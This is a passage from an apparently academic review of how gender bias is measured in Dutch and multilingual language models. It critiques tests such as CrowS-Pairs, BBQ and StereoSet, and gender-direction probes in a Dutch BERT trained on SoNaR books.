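The Dutch word "zij" means both "she" and "they", and "haar" means both "her" and "hair". This spoils tests on word vectors, where each word has a single vector for all its meanings. Subtracting the vector for "hij" (he) from the one for "zij" gives a direction that is partly female and partly plural. Klein and colleagues therefore left "zij" and "haar" out of the word list from which they derived their gender direction. Yu, Kim and colleagues (*What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, 2024) likewise dropped German "sie" (she) because it can also be a polite "you".

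Tests on whole sentences are less affected, because the verb usually shows whether "zij" means "she" or "they" ("zij is" means "she is", and "zij zijn" means "they are"). But the CrowS-Pairs formula hides the verb too. When "huilde" is hidden in the pair "Zij huilde op het werk" and "Hij huilde op het werk" ("She/He cried at work"), plural verbs such as "huilden" fit after "Zij" but not after "Hij". If plural verbs take half of the probability after "Zij", the log-probability of every singular verb falls by ln 2, or 0.69, which is almost as large as the entire gap of 0.73 in the earlier English example. The sentence about the woman would lose this amount whatever the model had learned about crying. A stereotype about women would therefore look weaker than it is, and one about men stronger. Using "de vrouw" and "de man" avoids the problem.

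### The first Dutch tests

Researchers began testing Dutch models in 2020, starting with ones that are small by today's standards. In *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020) translated the WEAT word lists, leaving out "zij", and applied them to six sets of Dutch word vectors. One test compared male and female names on career and family words. Two others used words such as "grandfather" and "grandmother", one comparing maths with art and the other science with art.

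Fifteen of the 18 effect sizes were significant at the 5% level, and the largest was 1.87, close to the maximum of 2. Two of the three exceptions came from the names test on vectors built from the Dutch SoNaR corpus. The names in that test came from the English lists and may be too rare in Dutch text to get good vectors.

Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis also tested BERTje and RobBERT, two masked models pretrained on Dutch. They put the words into bland sentences such as "Dit is een …" ("This is a …") and compared vectors for the whole sentence. Seven of 12 gender tests were significant, but no effect size was above 0.68. They concluded that these models were less biased than the word vectors. Their evidence is weak because vector tests are unreliable for BERT-type models. Kurita and colleagues found no significant association in any of five categories when they ran a vector test on English BERT,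 but they found one in all five with their probability score.

In *RobBERT*, Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2020) used probabilities from the start to test their model, which they had trained on 6.6 billion words of Dutch web text. They took the list of jobs for which Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected ratings of how male or female each job seems, and translated it by hand. They followed the European Parliament's guidelines on gender-neutral language, so they chose "advocaat" over "advocate". The model then filled the gap in three sentence templates, and they compared how high "hij" and "zij" ranked among its candidates.

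One template was a control, in which somebody "goes to a" plumber, nurse and so on. The job doesn't indicate the visitor's gender, and the difference in rank did not depend on how male or female the job seemed. But "hij" ranked above "zij" for every job on the list. In the other two templates, the pronoun referred to the person with the job. There, the ranks followed the perceived gender of the job, but "hij" still came first for every job except "actrice" (actress). RobBERT's makers suspected that men appear more often in the training text. The control is well designed because it measures the male default in a sentence where stereotypes about the job should play no part.

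### Whether a general preference for "hij" is bias

RobBERT's developers counted the general preference for "hij" as bias, but not the links between pronouns and particular jobs, because such links can be expected in a language with gendered job titles. Kurita and colleagues take the opposite view, as Delobelle and colleagues point out in their survey of bias measures. Their bias score for a job is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". They calculate each association by dividing the pronoun's probability with the job title by its probability without it, known as the prior, so any general preference for "he" drops out. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which applies the score to European languages, explains that a corpus may contain many more references to men, and that dividing by the prior isolates the contribution of a word such as "programmer".

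In this hypothetical example with invented probabilities, a Dutch model fills the gap in "… is een loodgieter" (plumber) and "… is een verpleegkundige" (a gender-neutral word for nurse).

| Sentence | "hij" | "zij" | Log of the ratio | After subtracting the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … is een (hidden word) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | |
| … is een loodgieter | 0.56 | 0.04 | 2.64 | 1.25 |
| … is een verpleegkundige | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 | −0.98 |

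On the RobBERT view, this model is biased because it rates "hij" as more likely than "zij" even for a nurse and when the job is unspecified. On Kurita's view, the model is biased because "loodgieter" shifts its predictions towards "hij" and "verpleegkundige" shifts them towards "zij", and the 1.39 in the top row doesn't matter.

Another model could give both pronouns 0.25 when the job is hidden, with each job title multiplying the probabilities by the same factors as before. For a plumber, it would give "hij" 0.35 and "zij" 0.10; for a nurse, 0.19 and 0.50. Its corrected scores would again be 1.25 and −0.98, so Kurita's score does not distinguish the two models, even though they would write about nurses quite differently.

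The same disagreement shows up in measurements of real Dutch models. In *FairDistillation*, Delobelle and Berendt (2022) changed RobBERT's predictions so that "hij" and "zij" always had equal probability, then trained a smaller model to imitate them. They compared this model with RobBERT itself and with a copy trained on the unchanged predictions.

| Model | Average rank difference (negative: "hij" ahead) | Prior-corrected score |
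|---|---|---|
| RobBERT | −7.47 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary copy | −6.66 | −0.45 |
| Copy with equalised pronouns | −3.98 | 1.14 |

Equalising the pronouns removed almost half the bias as measured by the rank difference, while ordinary copying removed little. On the corrected score, equalising achieved nothing, while ordinary copying removed the job stereotype and even slightly reversed it. Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2022) made the ordinary copy and three others in *RobBERTje*, and reported lower corrected scores for all four, between 0.04 and −0.67, against 1.10 for RobBERT. Each copy was trained only once, so chance could account for some of these differences, but probably not for the disagreement between the two measures. The equalised copy was trained to lose the general preference, which the corrected score leaves out.

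Delobelle and Berendt defend the RobBERT view by arguing that some Dutch job titles are gendered, so a correlation between job and pronoun is not necessarily undesirable. That holds for "actrice", but "loodgieter" has no gendered ending to explain a link with "hij". RobBERT's developers deliberately chose unmarked titles, so most of the correlation they set aside was probably stereotyping. Kurita's approach has the opposite flaw, because it corrects for a male default that applies equally to all jobs. That default is still a problem for someone who gets a text in which every unnamed doctor and teacher is "hij". The rank difference mostly measures the male default, while the corrected score measures stereotyped association. A study that reports only one can mislead readers about which of two models does worse on the other.

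The subtraction may not remove the whole default. After correction, Kurita and colleagues still found English BERT leaning male for 88.5% of well-paid job titles, 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. A stereotype is unlikely to make men both more honest and more dishonest, so a sentence with two gaps is probably a poor estimate of how often the model would choose "he" in general. A Dutch version of the trait test would have a further problem. Dutch speakers also use "hij" for many inanimate things, so "Hij is betrouwbaar" ("He is reliable") could be about a car.

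### What translation does to a test

Translating a test carries over the culture it came from as well as its grammar. The best-documented case is *French CrowS-Pairs* (2022), in which Névéol, Dupont and colleagues adapted the American sentence pairs and found cultural traits specific to the United States. Some pairs rely on stereotypes about African Americans that have no direct French counterpart. Translation alone would also have left out stereotypes that exist only in France, so Névéol and colleagues added some, producing a set of 1,677 French pairs.

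Foreign stereotypes can distort a comparison between a monolingual and a multilingual model. Suppose 80 of 200 translated pairs describe stereotypes that Dutch writers don't share. A Dutch-only model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 65% of the other 120 pairs and in half of the 80 foreign ones, which gives a stereotype score of 59. A multilingual model has the same result on the 120 pairs, but it has learned some American stereotypes from English text and prefers the stereotyped sentence in 60% of the foreign pairs, so its score is 63. The whole difference comes from American stereotypes, which a single overall score doesn't show. Gender pairs probably suffer less from this problem than pairs about race, because many gender stereotypes are common to the Netherlands and the United States. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis found strong associations even with translated word lists.

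Grammar causes a separate problem, because a minimal pair in English may not stay minimal in translation. "My sister is too emotional" and "My brother is too emotional" differ in one word. In French they become "Ma sœur est trop émotive" and "Mon frère est trop émotif", which share only "est" and "trop" ("is" and "too"). The CrowS-Pairs formula scores only the shared words, so it leaves out the adjective that carries the stereotype. If the tester scores the adjective anyway, the result also depends on how common "émotive" and "émotif" are and on how the tokenizer splits them.

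Dutch is easier here, since its adjectives don't change with a person's gender: both siblings are "te emotioneel" (too emotional). But "meisje" (girl) is grammatically neuter and "jongen" (boy) is not, so a clever girl is "een slim meisje" and a clever boy is "een slimme jongen". The articles also differ, as in "het meisje" and "de jongen". Anyone translating a test with children in it, such as BBQ's maths-class scene, has to work around this. One or more of these problems arose in later tests that include Dutch, such as *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025), MBBQ (a multilingual version of BBQ) and EuroGEST.

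Sometimes gender disappears in translation. Yu and colleagues searched a collection of translated TED talks for English sentences with a gendered word, then checked whether the translations contained a word from their list of gendered words. This was true of 91.7% of the German translations, 81.5% of the Spanish, 36.6% of the Japanese and 19.0% of the Arabic. They did not check Dutch. Part of the shortfall, especially in Arabic and Russian, is because a word list misses many inflected forms. But Japanese speakers also often leave out "he" and "she", and Indonesian translators often choose neutral words because gendered ones would sound unnatural. A test that assumes every translation has kept its gender will treat these neutral sentences as male or female.

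Changing the type of model also causes problems. BLOOM's developers tested their large multilingual model on the French CrowS-Pairs, but they had to adapt the test because it was designed for masked models and BLOOM is a left-to-right model. *BLOOM* (2022) warns that the original validation does not automatically carry over and that the results are harder to compare with other CrowS-Pairs results.

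Switching to a native-language model solves none of these problems. In Bartl's study, the model whose scores followed the endings was German. Yu and colleagues tested a separate model for each of five languages, and their results often flipped when they scored the same sentences with a different formula. Training on Dutch alone can rule out English text as the source of a score. The tester still has to change the test sentences to find out whether the score reflects a stereotype, an ending such as "-ster" or the plural sense of "zij".

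## A Dutch model trained from scratch

Klein and colleagues pretrained their Dutch BERT on books that other researchers can obtain. They saved copies of the model during training to see when it began to separate male words from female ones. They then tested whether a sentence such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber") makes the model represent the plumber as a woman.

### The books and the model

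The books come from SoNaR, a 500-million-word collection of written Dutch, from newspapers and legal texts to chat messages, that universities in the Netherlands and Flanders compiled between 2009 and 2011. In *Balancing SoNaR*, Reynaert, Oostdijk and colleagues planned for 75 million words of printed books, but a major publisher turned out to have most of its titles only on paper. Klein and colleagues worked with 508 books containing about 26 million words. *Various SoNaR Corpora*, from the Instituut voor de Nederlandse Taal, lists a version for non-commercial use, so other researchers can search the same books for an explanation of the model's behaviour.

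About 21 million of the words were used for training, and the rest, kept as whole books, were used for validation and testing. The model has 12 layers, represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and went through the training books 100 times. RobBERT, the Dutch model that ranked "hij" above "zij" for nearly every job, had about 250 times as much text.

By the end of training, the loss on unseen books was 2.23, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 11%. The loss had levelled off, which Klein and colleagues take as a sign that the model had a stable representation of Dutch. The plateau suggests that further training would have helped little, but it doesn't show how good the model's Dutch was, and they report no grammar test.

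### When gender becomes separable

To find out whether a saved copy of the model distinguished gender, Klein and colleagues used 31 pairs of words with a fixed gender, such as "vader" and "moeder" (father and mother) or "koning" and "koningin" (king and queen). They collected up to 200 occurrences of each word from the training books, 9,968 in all, and took the word's vector from the model's last layer each time. They then trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to tell male words from female ones. It looks for a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

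$$\langle w,x\rangle+b$$

is positive when $x$ is the vector of a male word and negative when it is the vector of a female word. The angle brackets mean that each of the 768 numbers in $x$ is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The list of weights is the gender direction. In each round of testing, the classifier had to label words that were missing from its own training set, so it couldn't succeed by memorising that "moeder" is female.

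Accuracy started at about 50%, or chance. It passed 68% by the end of the second epoch (an epoch is one full pass through the training books) and levelled off just above 92% after about epoch 20. The loss on unseen text fell suddenly between epochs 16 and 20, so the model probably learned to separate gender as part of a general improvement in its Dutch.

The method comes from *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022), which studied a small English LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text from left to right. The model was trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. The study's classifier reached about 93% after only three epochs, and Klein and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes gender more gradually. But the English epochs were over four times as long as the Dutch ones. Three English epochs contain 270 million words, compared with 420 million for 20 Dutch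 epochs, although overlaps between the Dutch training sequences would raise the Dutch figure.

The two models also store gender differently. In the LSTM, a classifier could reach about 90% accuracy using a single number from each word's vector. In the Dutch BERT, the best single number gave just over 77%, and leaving it out barely affected the full classifier.

Klein and colleagues also argue that the Dutch model encodes male gender diffusely, as a default, and female gender in a few specific places. They trained a separate classifier on each of the 768 numbers. Many recognised most of the male words, while several recognised fewer than 10% of the female ones.

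The pattern could also arise from input that carries no gender information. The data contained slightly more male occurrences (5,170) than female ones (4,798), so a classifier that can't tell them apart does best by always answering "male", which makes it recognise every male word and no female word. The conclusion may still be right, since van der Wal and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with a different measure.

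### Job titles with and without a female ending

For the main test, Klein and colleagues put job titles into the template "… is een …" ("… is a …"), with subjects such as "de man", "zij" and "de tante" (the aunt). Female subjects appeared with both the unmarked title and the one with a female ending. They classed a job as female-typed if women held more than half of the posts in the 2024 figures from Statistics Netherlands, and as male-typed otherwise. They combined all subjects and titles, leaving out ungrammatical sentences such as "De man is een verpleegster", and got 5,148 sentences.

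They took the vector of the job title $\vec a$ from each sentence and projected it onto the gender direction $\vec g$ of the trained model:

$$\text{bias}(\vec a)=\langle\vec g,\vec a\rangle$$

A positive result is labeled male and a negative one female. The label is correct if it matches the gender of the sentence's subject. Accuracy was 82.5% for stereotyped sentences and 43.7% for counter-stereotyped ones.

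These two averages mix several kinds of sentence, so the pattern is easier to see in the share of job titles labelled male. That share equals the accuracy for sentences about men, and 100% minus the accuracy for sentences about women.

| Job title | Correct, men (%) | Correct, women (%) | Labelled male, men (%) | Labelled male, women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed, unmarked | 93 | 9 | 93 | 91 |
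| Female-typed, unmarked | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Male-typed, female ending | – | 83 | – | 17 |
| Female-typed, female ending | – | 97 | – | 3 |

The comparison between men and women assumes that the sentences about each used the same unmarked titles. This should be true, because Klein and colleagues combined every subject with every title that was grammatical with it.

When the job title has no gender marking, the subject of the sentence has little effect on the share of male labels. Changing "de man" to "de vrouw" lowers that share by two points for male-typed jobs and does not change it for female-typed ones, while changing the type of job moves it by more than 50 points. A program that used only the job title would get almost the same accuracy. Adding a female ending to the title lowers the share of male labels by 74 points for male-typed jobs and 37 points for female-typed ones.

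When the title has no female ending, accuracy for female subjects falls from 60% on stereotyped sentences to 9% on counter-stereotyped ones. This 51-point drop is close to the 53-point drop for male subjects. The average drop for female subjects is only 32 points because half of the sentences about women use a title with a female ending, which the classifier usually labels correctly. The averages therefore don't support Klein and colleagues' inference that counter-stereotyped sentences about men disrupt the model more.

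They also write that unmarked titles systematically default to male. That is true of male-typed jobs, but the classifier labelled most unmarked female-typed titles as female. If both groups of jobs have equal weight, about 66% of unmarked titles are labelled male. The average therefore shows a male default, and the gap of about 52 points between the two groups looks like stereotyping.

The paper's significance tests treat every sentence as a separate observation. Since the subject has so little effect, the sentences about any one job are nearly duplicates, and the real sample is a few dozen jobs. The gap remains significant after correcting for this, since its standard error would be about 11 points with 25 jobs in each group.

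The job groupings may even have made the gap too small. Artists count as male-typed because 41% of them are women, and bar staff count as female-typed at 62.8%, so both groups include jobs with no strong stereotype. The labour figures are also newer than the books. Sketch Engine's *SoNaR* dates the corpus texts to between 1954 and 2011. Women made up 75.3% of bookkeepers in the 2024 figures, but a novel from 1970 may well have a male "boekhouder". A model that learned this from the book would score lower on the test, even though it had reproduced its corpus correctly.

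### What the job title's vector can miss

Klein and colleagues conclude that explicit cues often fail to override what the model has learned about a job. But their evidence concerns one vector, and the subject might have little effect on that vector for other reasons.

BERT uses the last layer to predict the token in each position. The vector for "loodgieter" therefore mainly has to identify that word, which is the same whether the plumber is a man or a woman. The model could keep the plumber's gender in the vector for "vrouw" and use it from there when a later word requires it. Klein and colleagues suggest examining the other layers to separate grammar from stereotype. Examining them would help here too.

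The classifier may also have learned the wrong kind of gender, because its training words, such as "moeder" and "koning", have the same gender in every sentence. The model might represent the gender that context gives to a word like "plumber" along a different direction, which this classifier would miss.

A direct test would hide the possessive in "De vrouw is loodgieter en pakt … gereedschap" ("The woman is a plumber and picks up … tools") and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "haar" (her) and "zijn" (his). If "zijn" were more probable, the model would be failing to use the subject's gender in its predictions. If "haar" were more probable, the subject's effect would be small only in the job title's vector. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the model on any task.

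Counting only male and female labels could also hide a shift. A female subject might lower a title's score from 2.0 to 0.5, and the label would still be male. This is unlikely to explain the result for female-typed jobs, though, because their labels are split 40 to 60 and a large shift should have changed at least some of them.

The position of that line is uncertain because the published formula for scoring job titles leaves out the classifier's constant $b$. If the actual calculation also left it out and $b$ was far from zero, the share of male labels could be too high or too low. The male default would then be less certain than the gap between the two groups of jobs.

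The result for female endings has a more specific weakness, because the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the endings themselves. Its training words included "koningin", "prinses", "barones" and "hertogin" (queen, princess, baroness and duchess), which have the same "-in" and "-es" endings as some female job titles and make up about 9% of the female examples. Klein and colleagues concede that their single direction mixes grammar with stereotype, and propose testing invented job titles such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", which differ in their ending but carry no stereotype.

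### From the vectors back to the books

Klein and colleagues state that any bias they observe comes directly from SoNaR. The model was trained on no other text, but some of the books in SoNaR may be translations from English.

SoNaR's makers set out to include both original Dutch writing and translations into Dutch. Radboud University's catalogue entry, *SoNaR*, nevertheless labels the corpus "monolingual" and "native". The first label is fair, but the second is misleading if readers take it to mean that Dutch speakers wrote everything in the corpus. Reynaert and colleagues mention that their processing may discard foreign-language passages longer than a phrase, which would remove some English quotations but not a novel translated into Dutch.

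Klein and colleagues do not report how many of the 508 books are translations, but their word counts suggest that some are. The training books contain "mister" at least 200 times, "miss" 150 times, "lady" 80 times and "lord" 71 times. One would expect these words in translated British and American novels, though Dutch authors sometimes use them too. In 2019, translations made up 54.8% of the fiction titles published in the Netherlands, and in 2012 about 63% of all translated books came from English. If the fiction in the corpus had the same mix, about a third of it would be translated from English. The actual share could be very different, because SoNaR depended on which publishers agreed to donate texts.

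A stereotype's English origin matters a good deal for a claim about how Dutch authors write, but it hardly matters for a study of what Dutch readers encounter, since they also read translations.

Nobody has yet shown which passages produced the result. Klein and colleagues kept the books' natural imbalance between men and women, but they do not report how often each job appears with either. Some jobs on their list, such as "hr-medewerker" (HR employee) and "logistiek medewerker" (logistics employee), are probably rare in novels. If they appeared only a few times in the books, the model may have represented them mainly through "medewerker", which is part of several male-typed and female-typed titles. Counts would show which jobs appeared often enough for the model to learn anything about them.

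The paper describes one trained model and doesn't mention repeating the training with other seeds. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain a 52-point gap, but it could explain the labels for individual jobs, since these varied so much between seeds in English BERT models.

The study also has no comparison model, so it cannot show whether training only on Dutch made a difference. The model is small enough that it should be feasible to train a bilingual counterpart on the same 508 books plus English fiction.

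Van der Wal and colleagues went further in relating their English model's bias to its training corpus. They trained the model with three seeds and counted how often 54 job titles appeared near male and female words in the corpus. "Nurse" occurred 783 times and "receptionist" 66 times, and the model developed a female bias for "nurse" first. Over the first few epochs, a title's frequency became a worse predictor of its bias, while the share of men and women in the job became a better one. The correlation between that share and the bias was about 0.4 by the end of training.

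To test whether the gender direction had a causal effect, they also removed it from the word vectors at the model's input, then looked for any remaining direction that separated male from female words and removed that too. They measured bias by how much closer the model's representation of a sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" was to the version with "man" than to the version with "woman". After three removals, this bias had fallen sharply, and the model predicted words almost as well as before. The gender direction therefore affected how the model processed whole sentences, which the Dutch study has not shown for its own direction. However, a single removal reduced the female bias of job titles at the input but increased the male bias, so one direction did not capture both equally well.

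Even with this much access, van der Wal and colleagues could not say which patterns in the text had led the model to reflect the labour statistics. The difference between a job's association with male and with female words in Wikipedia correlated at only 0.33 with those statistics.

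## Experiments that vary the pretraining languages

Unlike Klein and colleagues, two research groups have trained sets of models that share an architecture and a training recipe but differ in their languages. Nie and colleagues measured stereotypes, but not in Dutch, while Mukherjee and colleagues included Dutch but measured how models represent words in general.

### Five languages, apart and together

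Nie and colleagues trained five monolingual models, in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and a sixth model on all five languages. Each model has about 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 52 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. The multilingual corpus combines a 20% sample of each monolingual corpus, so its German text comes from the same pool as the German-only model's. This largely removes register as a confound. However, the multilingual model has a larger vocabulary (100,352 tokens against 32,768), which adds 200 million parameters.

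They used DeepL to translate CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. The table gives the CrowS-Pairs results as points above or below 50, along with accuracy on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with four answer options.

| Test language | All pairs, monolingual | All pairs, multilingual | Gender, monolingual | Gender, multilingual | Belebele, monolingual (%) | Belebele, multilingual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
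| German | 8.6 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 35.3 | 27.8 |
| English | 10.9 | −1.6 | 14.1 | −3.8 | 31.7 | 27.0 |
| Spanish | 13.5 | 0.1 | 6.2 | −0.3 | 35.2 | 27.8 |
| French | 10.6 | −1.7 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| Italian | 7.8 | −7.1 | 7.2 | −2.2 | 33.3 | 27.2 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that multilingual training "effectively mitigates bias". The change in gender bias is large. The percentages fit a set of 320 gender pairs, not the original 262, so the group apparently used a revised version. With 320 pairs, a model choosing at random would score within 5.5 points of 50% about 95% of the time. All five monolingual models score outside that range, while the multilingual model scores inside it in every language.

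The Italian average is harder to read as a reduction in bias. The Italian-only model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 57.8% of pairs, and the multilingual model prefers the other sentence in 57.1%, so the two are nearly the same distance from 50%. Pairs about race contributed more to the reversal than any other category, though well under half of it. Their stereotype score fell from 50.4 to 33.9, whereas a model without racial stereotypes would score near 50.

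One possible reason is the scoring method. The paper gives the original CrowS-Pairs formula, which leaves out the words that name the social group, but also describes comparing the overall likelihood of each sentence. The original formula doesn't work unchanged for left-to-right models such as these. If the group words did count, their frequency would affect the score. This might also explain why the multilingual model scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 87% of the French pairs about sexual orientation, slightly more than the French-only model did. The stereotyped sentences tend to mention gay people, and writers seldom call anyone heterosexual.

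The translated pairs are also a crude measure of bias. A Spanish speaker checked 58 of the DeepL translations and found no stereotype in 16 of them. Pairs without a stereotype pull every model's score towards 50.

### The BBQ answers

BBQ should be a useful second check because it tests models' answers to questions instead of comparing sentences. Averaged over all kinds of bias, the multilingual model was more accurate in every language (32.6 to 35.0%) than the monolingual models (26.6 to 28.1%). But choosing at random among BBQ's three answer options would score 33.3%.

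The monolingual models fell below that because they chose "unknown" in only 4 to 7% of the ambiguous questions, where it is the right answer. The multilingual model chose it in 22 to 29%. In the clear contexts, where "unknown" is always wrong, the multilingual model was less accurate than the monolingual ones (41 to 44%, against 47 to 49%). Nie and colleagues suggest that mixing languages made the model more cautious.

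The lower accuracy in clear contexts may only reflect the extra "unknown" answers, rather than weaker comprehension. If each model chose "unknown" as often in clear contexts as in ambiguous ones, then in German the multilingual model named a person in 72% of its answers and was right in 56% of those. The German-only model was right in 52% of the answers in which it named a person. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two people at random.

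Even this caution was almost absent on the gender questions. The multilingual model answered "unknown" to at most 2.9% of the ambiguous ones in any language, and the monolingual models to at most 1.0%. In clear contexts, where the text gave the answer, all the models got between 45.6% and 52.4% of the gender questions right, so they were in effect guessing between two people.

The table gives the BBQ bias scores for clear contexts from the paper's appendix. Positive scores indicate bias toward the stereotype. The averages use absolute values, so they show the typical size of the bias but not its direction.

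| Test language | Average size, monolingual | Average size, multilingual | Gender, monolingual | Gender, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.2 | 5.8 | −0.2 | 8.6 |
| English | 8.2 | 6.2 | −11.3 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.2 | −0.6 |
| French | 5.3 | 8.6 | −1.8 | 4.5 |
| Italian | 7.3 | 7.3 | −6.8 | −4.5 |

The multilingual model has a smaller average bias in English and Spanish, a larger one in French and a slightly larger one in German. The gender scores follow no pattern, as expected from models that can't answer the questions. The paper also reports scores for ambiguous contexts, but these provide no separate evidence because each is, to within rounding, the clear-context score multiplied by one minus the model's overall accuracy.

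So the claim that multilingual training reduces gender bias rests on CrowS-Pairs alone, and on one training run per model.

### Could the multilingual model just be weaker?

The multilingual model was trained on 10.4 billion tokens of each language, a fifth as many as the monolingual models. Its Belebele scores suggest that it learned less. The test has 900 questions, so random guessing would score between 22 and 28% about 95% of the time, and the multilingual model scored clearly above that range only in French.

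A model that doesn't understand a sentence can't tell whether it is stereotyped. Suppose a model understands a share $k$ of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, and that a fully competent model with the same associations would score $s$. Its expected stereotype score is

$$50+k\,(s-50)$$

If $s$ is 60, a model that can interpret half the pairs scores 55, and a model that can interpret none of them scores 50, the same as an unbiased model.

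*StereoSet* (2020) deals with this problem by adding a meaningless option to each test item. The language modelling score is the percentage of items in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. *StereoSet* then combines this score ($lms$) with the stereotype score ($ss$):

$$icat=lms\cdot\frac{\min(ss,\,100-ss)}{50}$$

An ideal model gets a combined score of 100 and a random one gets 50. A capable model with an $lms$ of 90 and an $ss$ of 60 gets 72, so it ranks above a model whose $ss$ is 50 because it is guessing. The combined score doesn't show whether $lms$ or $ss$ is responsible, so it is better to report both.

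The clearest example of a model's low skill in a language being mistaken for low bias comes from a study of Goa, India. In *AmchiBias*, Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026) wrote 313 minimal pairs about groups in Goan society and translated them into Konkani, the state's official language. They added a meaningless control sentence to each pair and tested five multilingual masked models in both the original language and Konkani.

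| Model | English, language modelling (%) | English, stereotype score | Konkani, language modelling (%) | Konkani, stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 76.4 | 53.4 | 43.5 | 50.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 82.4 | 61.0 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| MuRIL | 94.6 | 62.3 | 79.9 | 50.2 |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 88.6 | 50.2 | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 93.0 | 62.3 | 91.4 | 49.2 |

In Konkani, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa could not distinguish meaningful text from nonsense, so their stereotype scores are meaningless. IndicBERT-v2 handled Konkani almost as well as English, but its stereotype score was still 49.2. Barbosa and colleagues think its Konkani training text contains too little about Goan society for it to have learned the stereotypes. Only 12 of the pairs are about gender, so the study helps with interpreting scores near 50 but provides little evidence about gender bias.

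Turkish is a similar counterexample. *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (2023) reports that Turkish-only models were better at language modelling than multilingual ones and no more stereotyped. The test was a translation of StereoSet, whose American stereotypes may not fit Turkish. Skill in a language seems necessary for a high stereotype score but isn't sufficient.

A score near 50 can also hide strong preferences that cancel out. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested ten open models, some of them trained mainly on English, on English items and their translations into seven languages (Dutch was not among them). Kumar's scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Every model had a lower average stereotype score in each of the seven languages than in English. If the models had become indifferent, scores for single items would have moved closer to 0.5, but their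 average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in six of the other languages. In Hindi it was 0.08, which Kumar attributes to longer sentences diluting the difference. When a model leaned towards the stereotype in English, translating the item reversed the preference in 23% of cases, compared with 15% when Kumar only reworded the English.

Nie and colleagues published percentages of pairs, which don't show whether their multilingual model had little preference within each pair or strong preferences in both directions. Scores for each pair would show which it was.

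### How much low skill explains

Some of their other results fit the low-skill explanation. They tested Falcon-7B, a published model that supports English, German, French and Spanish but only limited Italian. Its three lowest gender scores were 50.6 in Italian, 58.8 in Spanish and 62.5 in German. These were also its three worst languages on Belebele, in the same order. However, that is only one model, and the five monolingual models don't show the same pattern. Of those five, the English-only model had the lowest Belebele score but the highest gender score.

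Belebele is also a poor guide to whether a model has learned enough of a language to have stereotypes in it, because a model can fail at answering questions about a passage and still have learned which words go together. In *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) trained a very small Dutch model that scored 23.9% on Belebele, which is no better than guessing, but chose the grammatical sentence in 90.5% of pairs on a test of agreement, for example between subject and verb.

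Two studies make it unlikely that 10.4 billion tokens were too few for a model to learn which jobs are associated with women. Klein and colleagues' Dutch model separated male-typed from female-typed jobs after training on about 21 million words of books. Even counting each of its 100 passes through the books as new text, it saw several times less text than the multilingual model saw in each language. Trhlik and colleagues found that their small English model's bias rose early in training and then levelled off, while its grammar and knowledge kept improving. Their bias score combined CrowS-Pairs, which Nie's group also used, with StereoSet, whereas Klein's test was of a different kind.

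The size of the drop is also hard to explain by low skill alone. Averaged over the five languages, the gender score fell from 59.8 to 49.9. For low skill to explain all of that, $k$ in the formula above would have to be close to zero, or about a half if chance pulled all five scores down together. Low skill probably explains part of the drop, but a model that has read billions of words of German shouldn't be guessing on nearly every German sentence.

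Nie and colleagues could check this with little extra work if they saved copies of their monolingual models during training. A German-only model trained on 10.4 billion tokens would have had as much German as the multilingual model. If it scored around 60 on the gender pairs, having less German text could not explain the multilingual model's 53.8, and the other four languages would be the likely cause. If it scored around 54, the amount of German would be enough to explain the result. A copy saved partway through training differs slightly from a finished model, but it would be close enough to tell these two outcomes apart.

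The comparison is directly useful to a developer limited to 52 billion training tokens in total. Spreading those tokens over five languages instead of one resulted in lower CrowS-Pairs scores and worse reading comprehension.

### A second language added to English

Mukherjee and colleagues separated the effect of a second language from the effect of the amount of text. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, using the same architecture, tokenizer and recipe. They trained each bilingual model on alternating, equal blocks of English and one other language: Dutch, German, French, Chinese, Persian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian or Indonesian.

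The group compared each bilingual model with English-only models that had either the same amount of English or the same total training. They ran each comparison twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with non-overlapping ones. In the table, 1,500 steps are about 49 million tokens.

| What is equal | English documents | English-only model | Bilingual model | Median difference beyond seeds |
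|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | shared | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | separate | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.18 |
| Total training | shared | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.53 |
| Total training | separate | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.32 |

The last column needs some explanation. The group took 50 contrasts, such as white and red, and 1,000 English words and phrases, such as "wedding dress". In each model, the contrast defines a direction from one end to the other, and the projection of "wedding dress" onto that direction shows where it lies between white and red. For each contrast, they averaged the absolute difference between two models $a$ and $b$ over the set $C$ of test words:

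$$D=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w\in C}\left|\langle x_w^a,u^a\rangle-\langle x_w^b,u^b\rangle\right|$$

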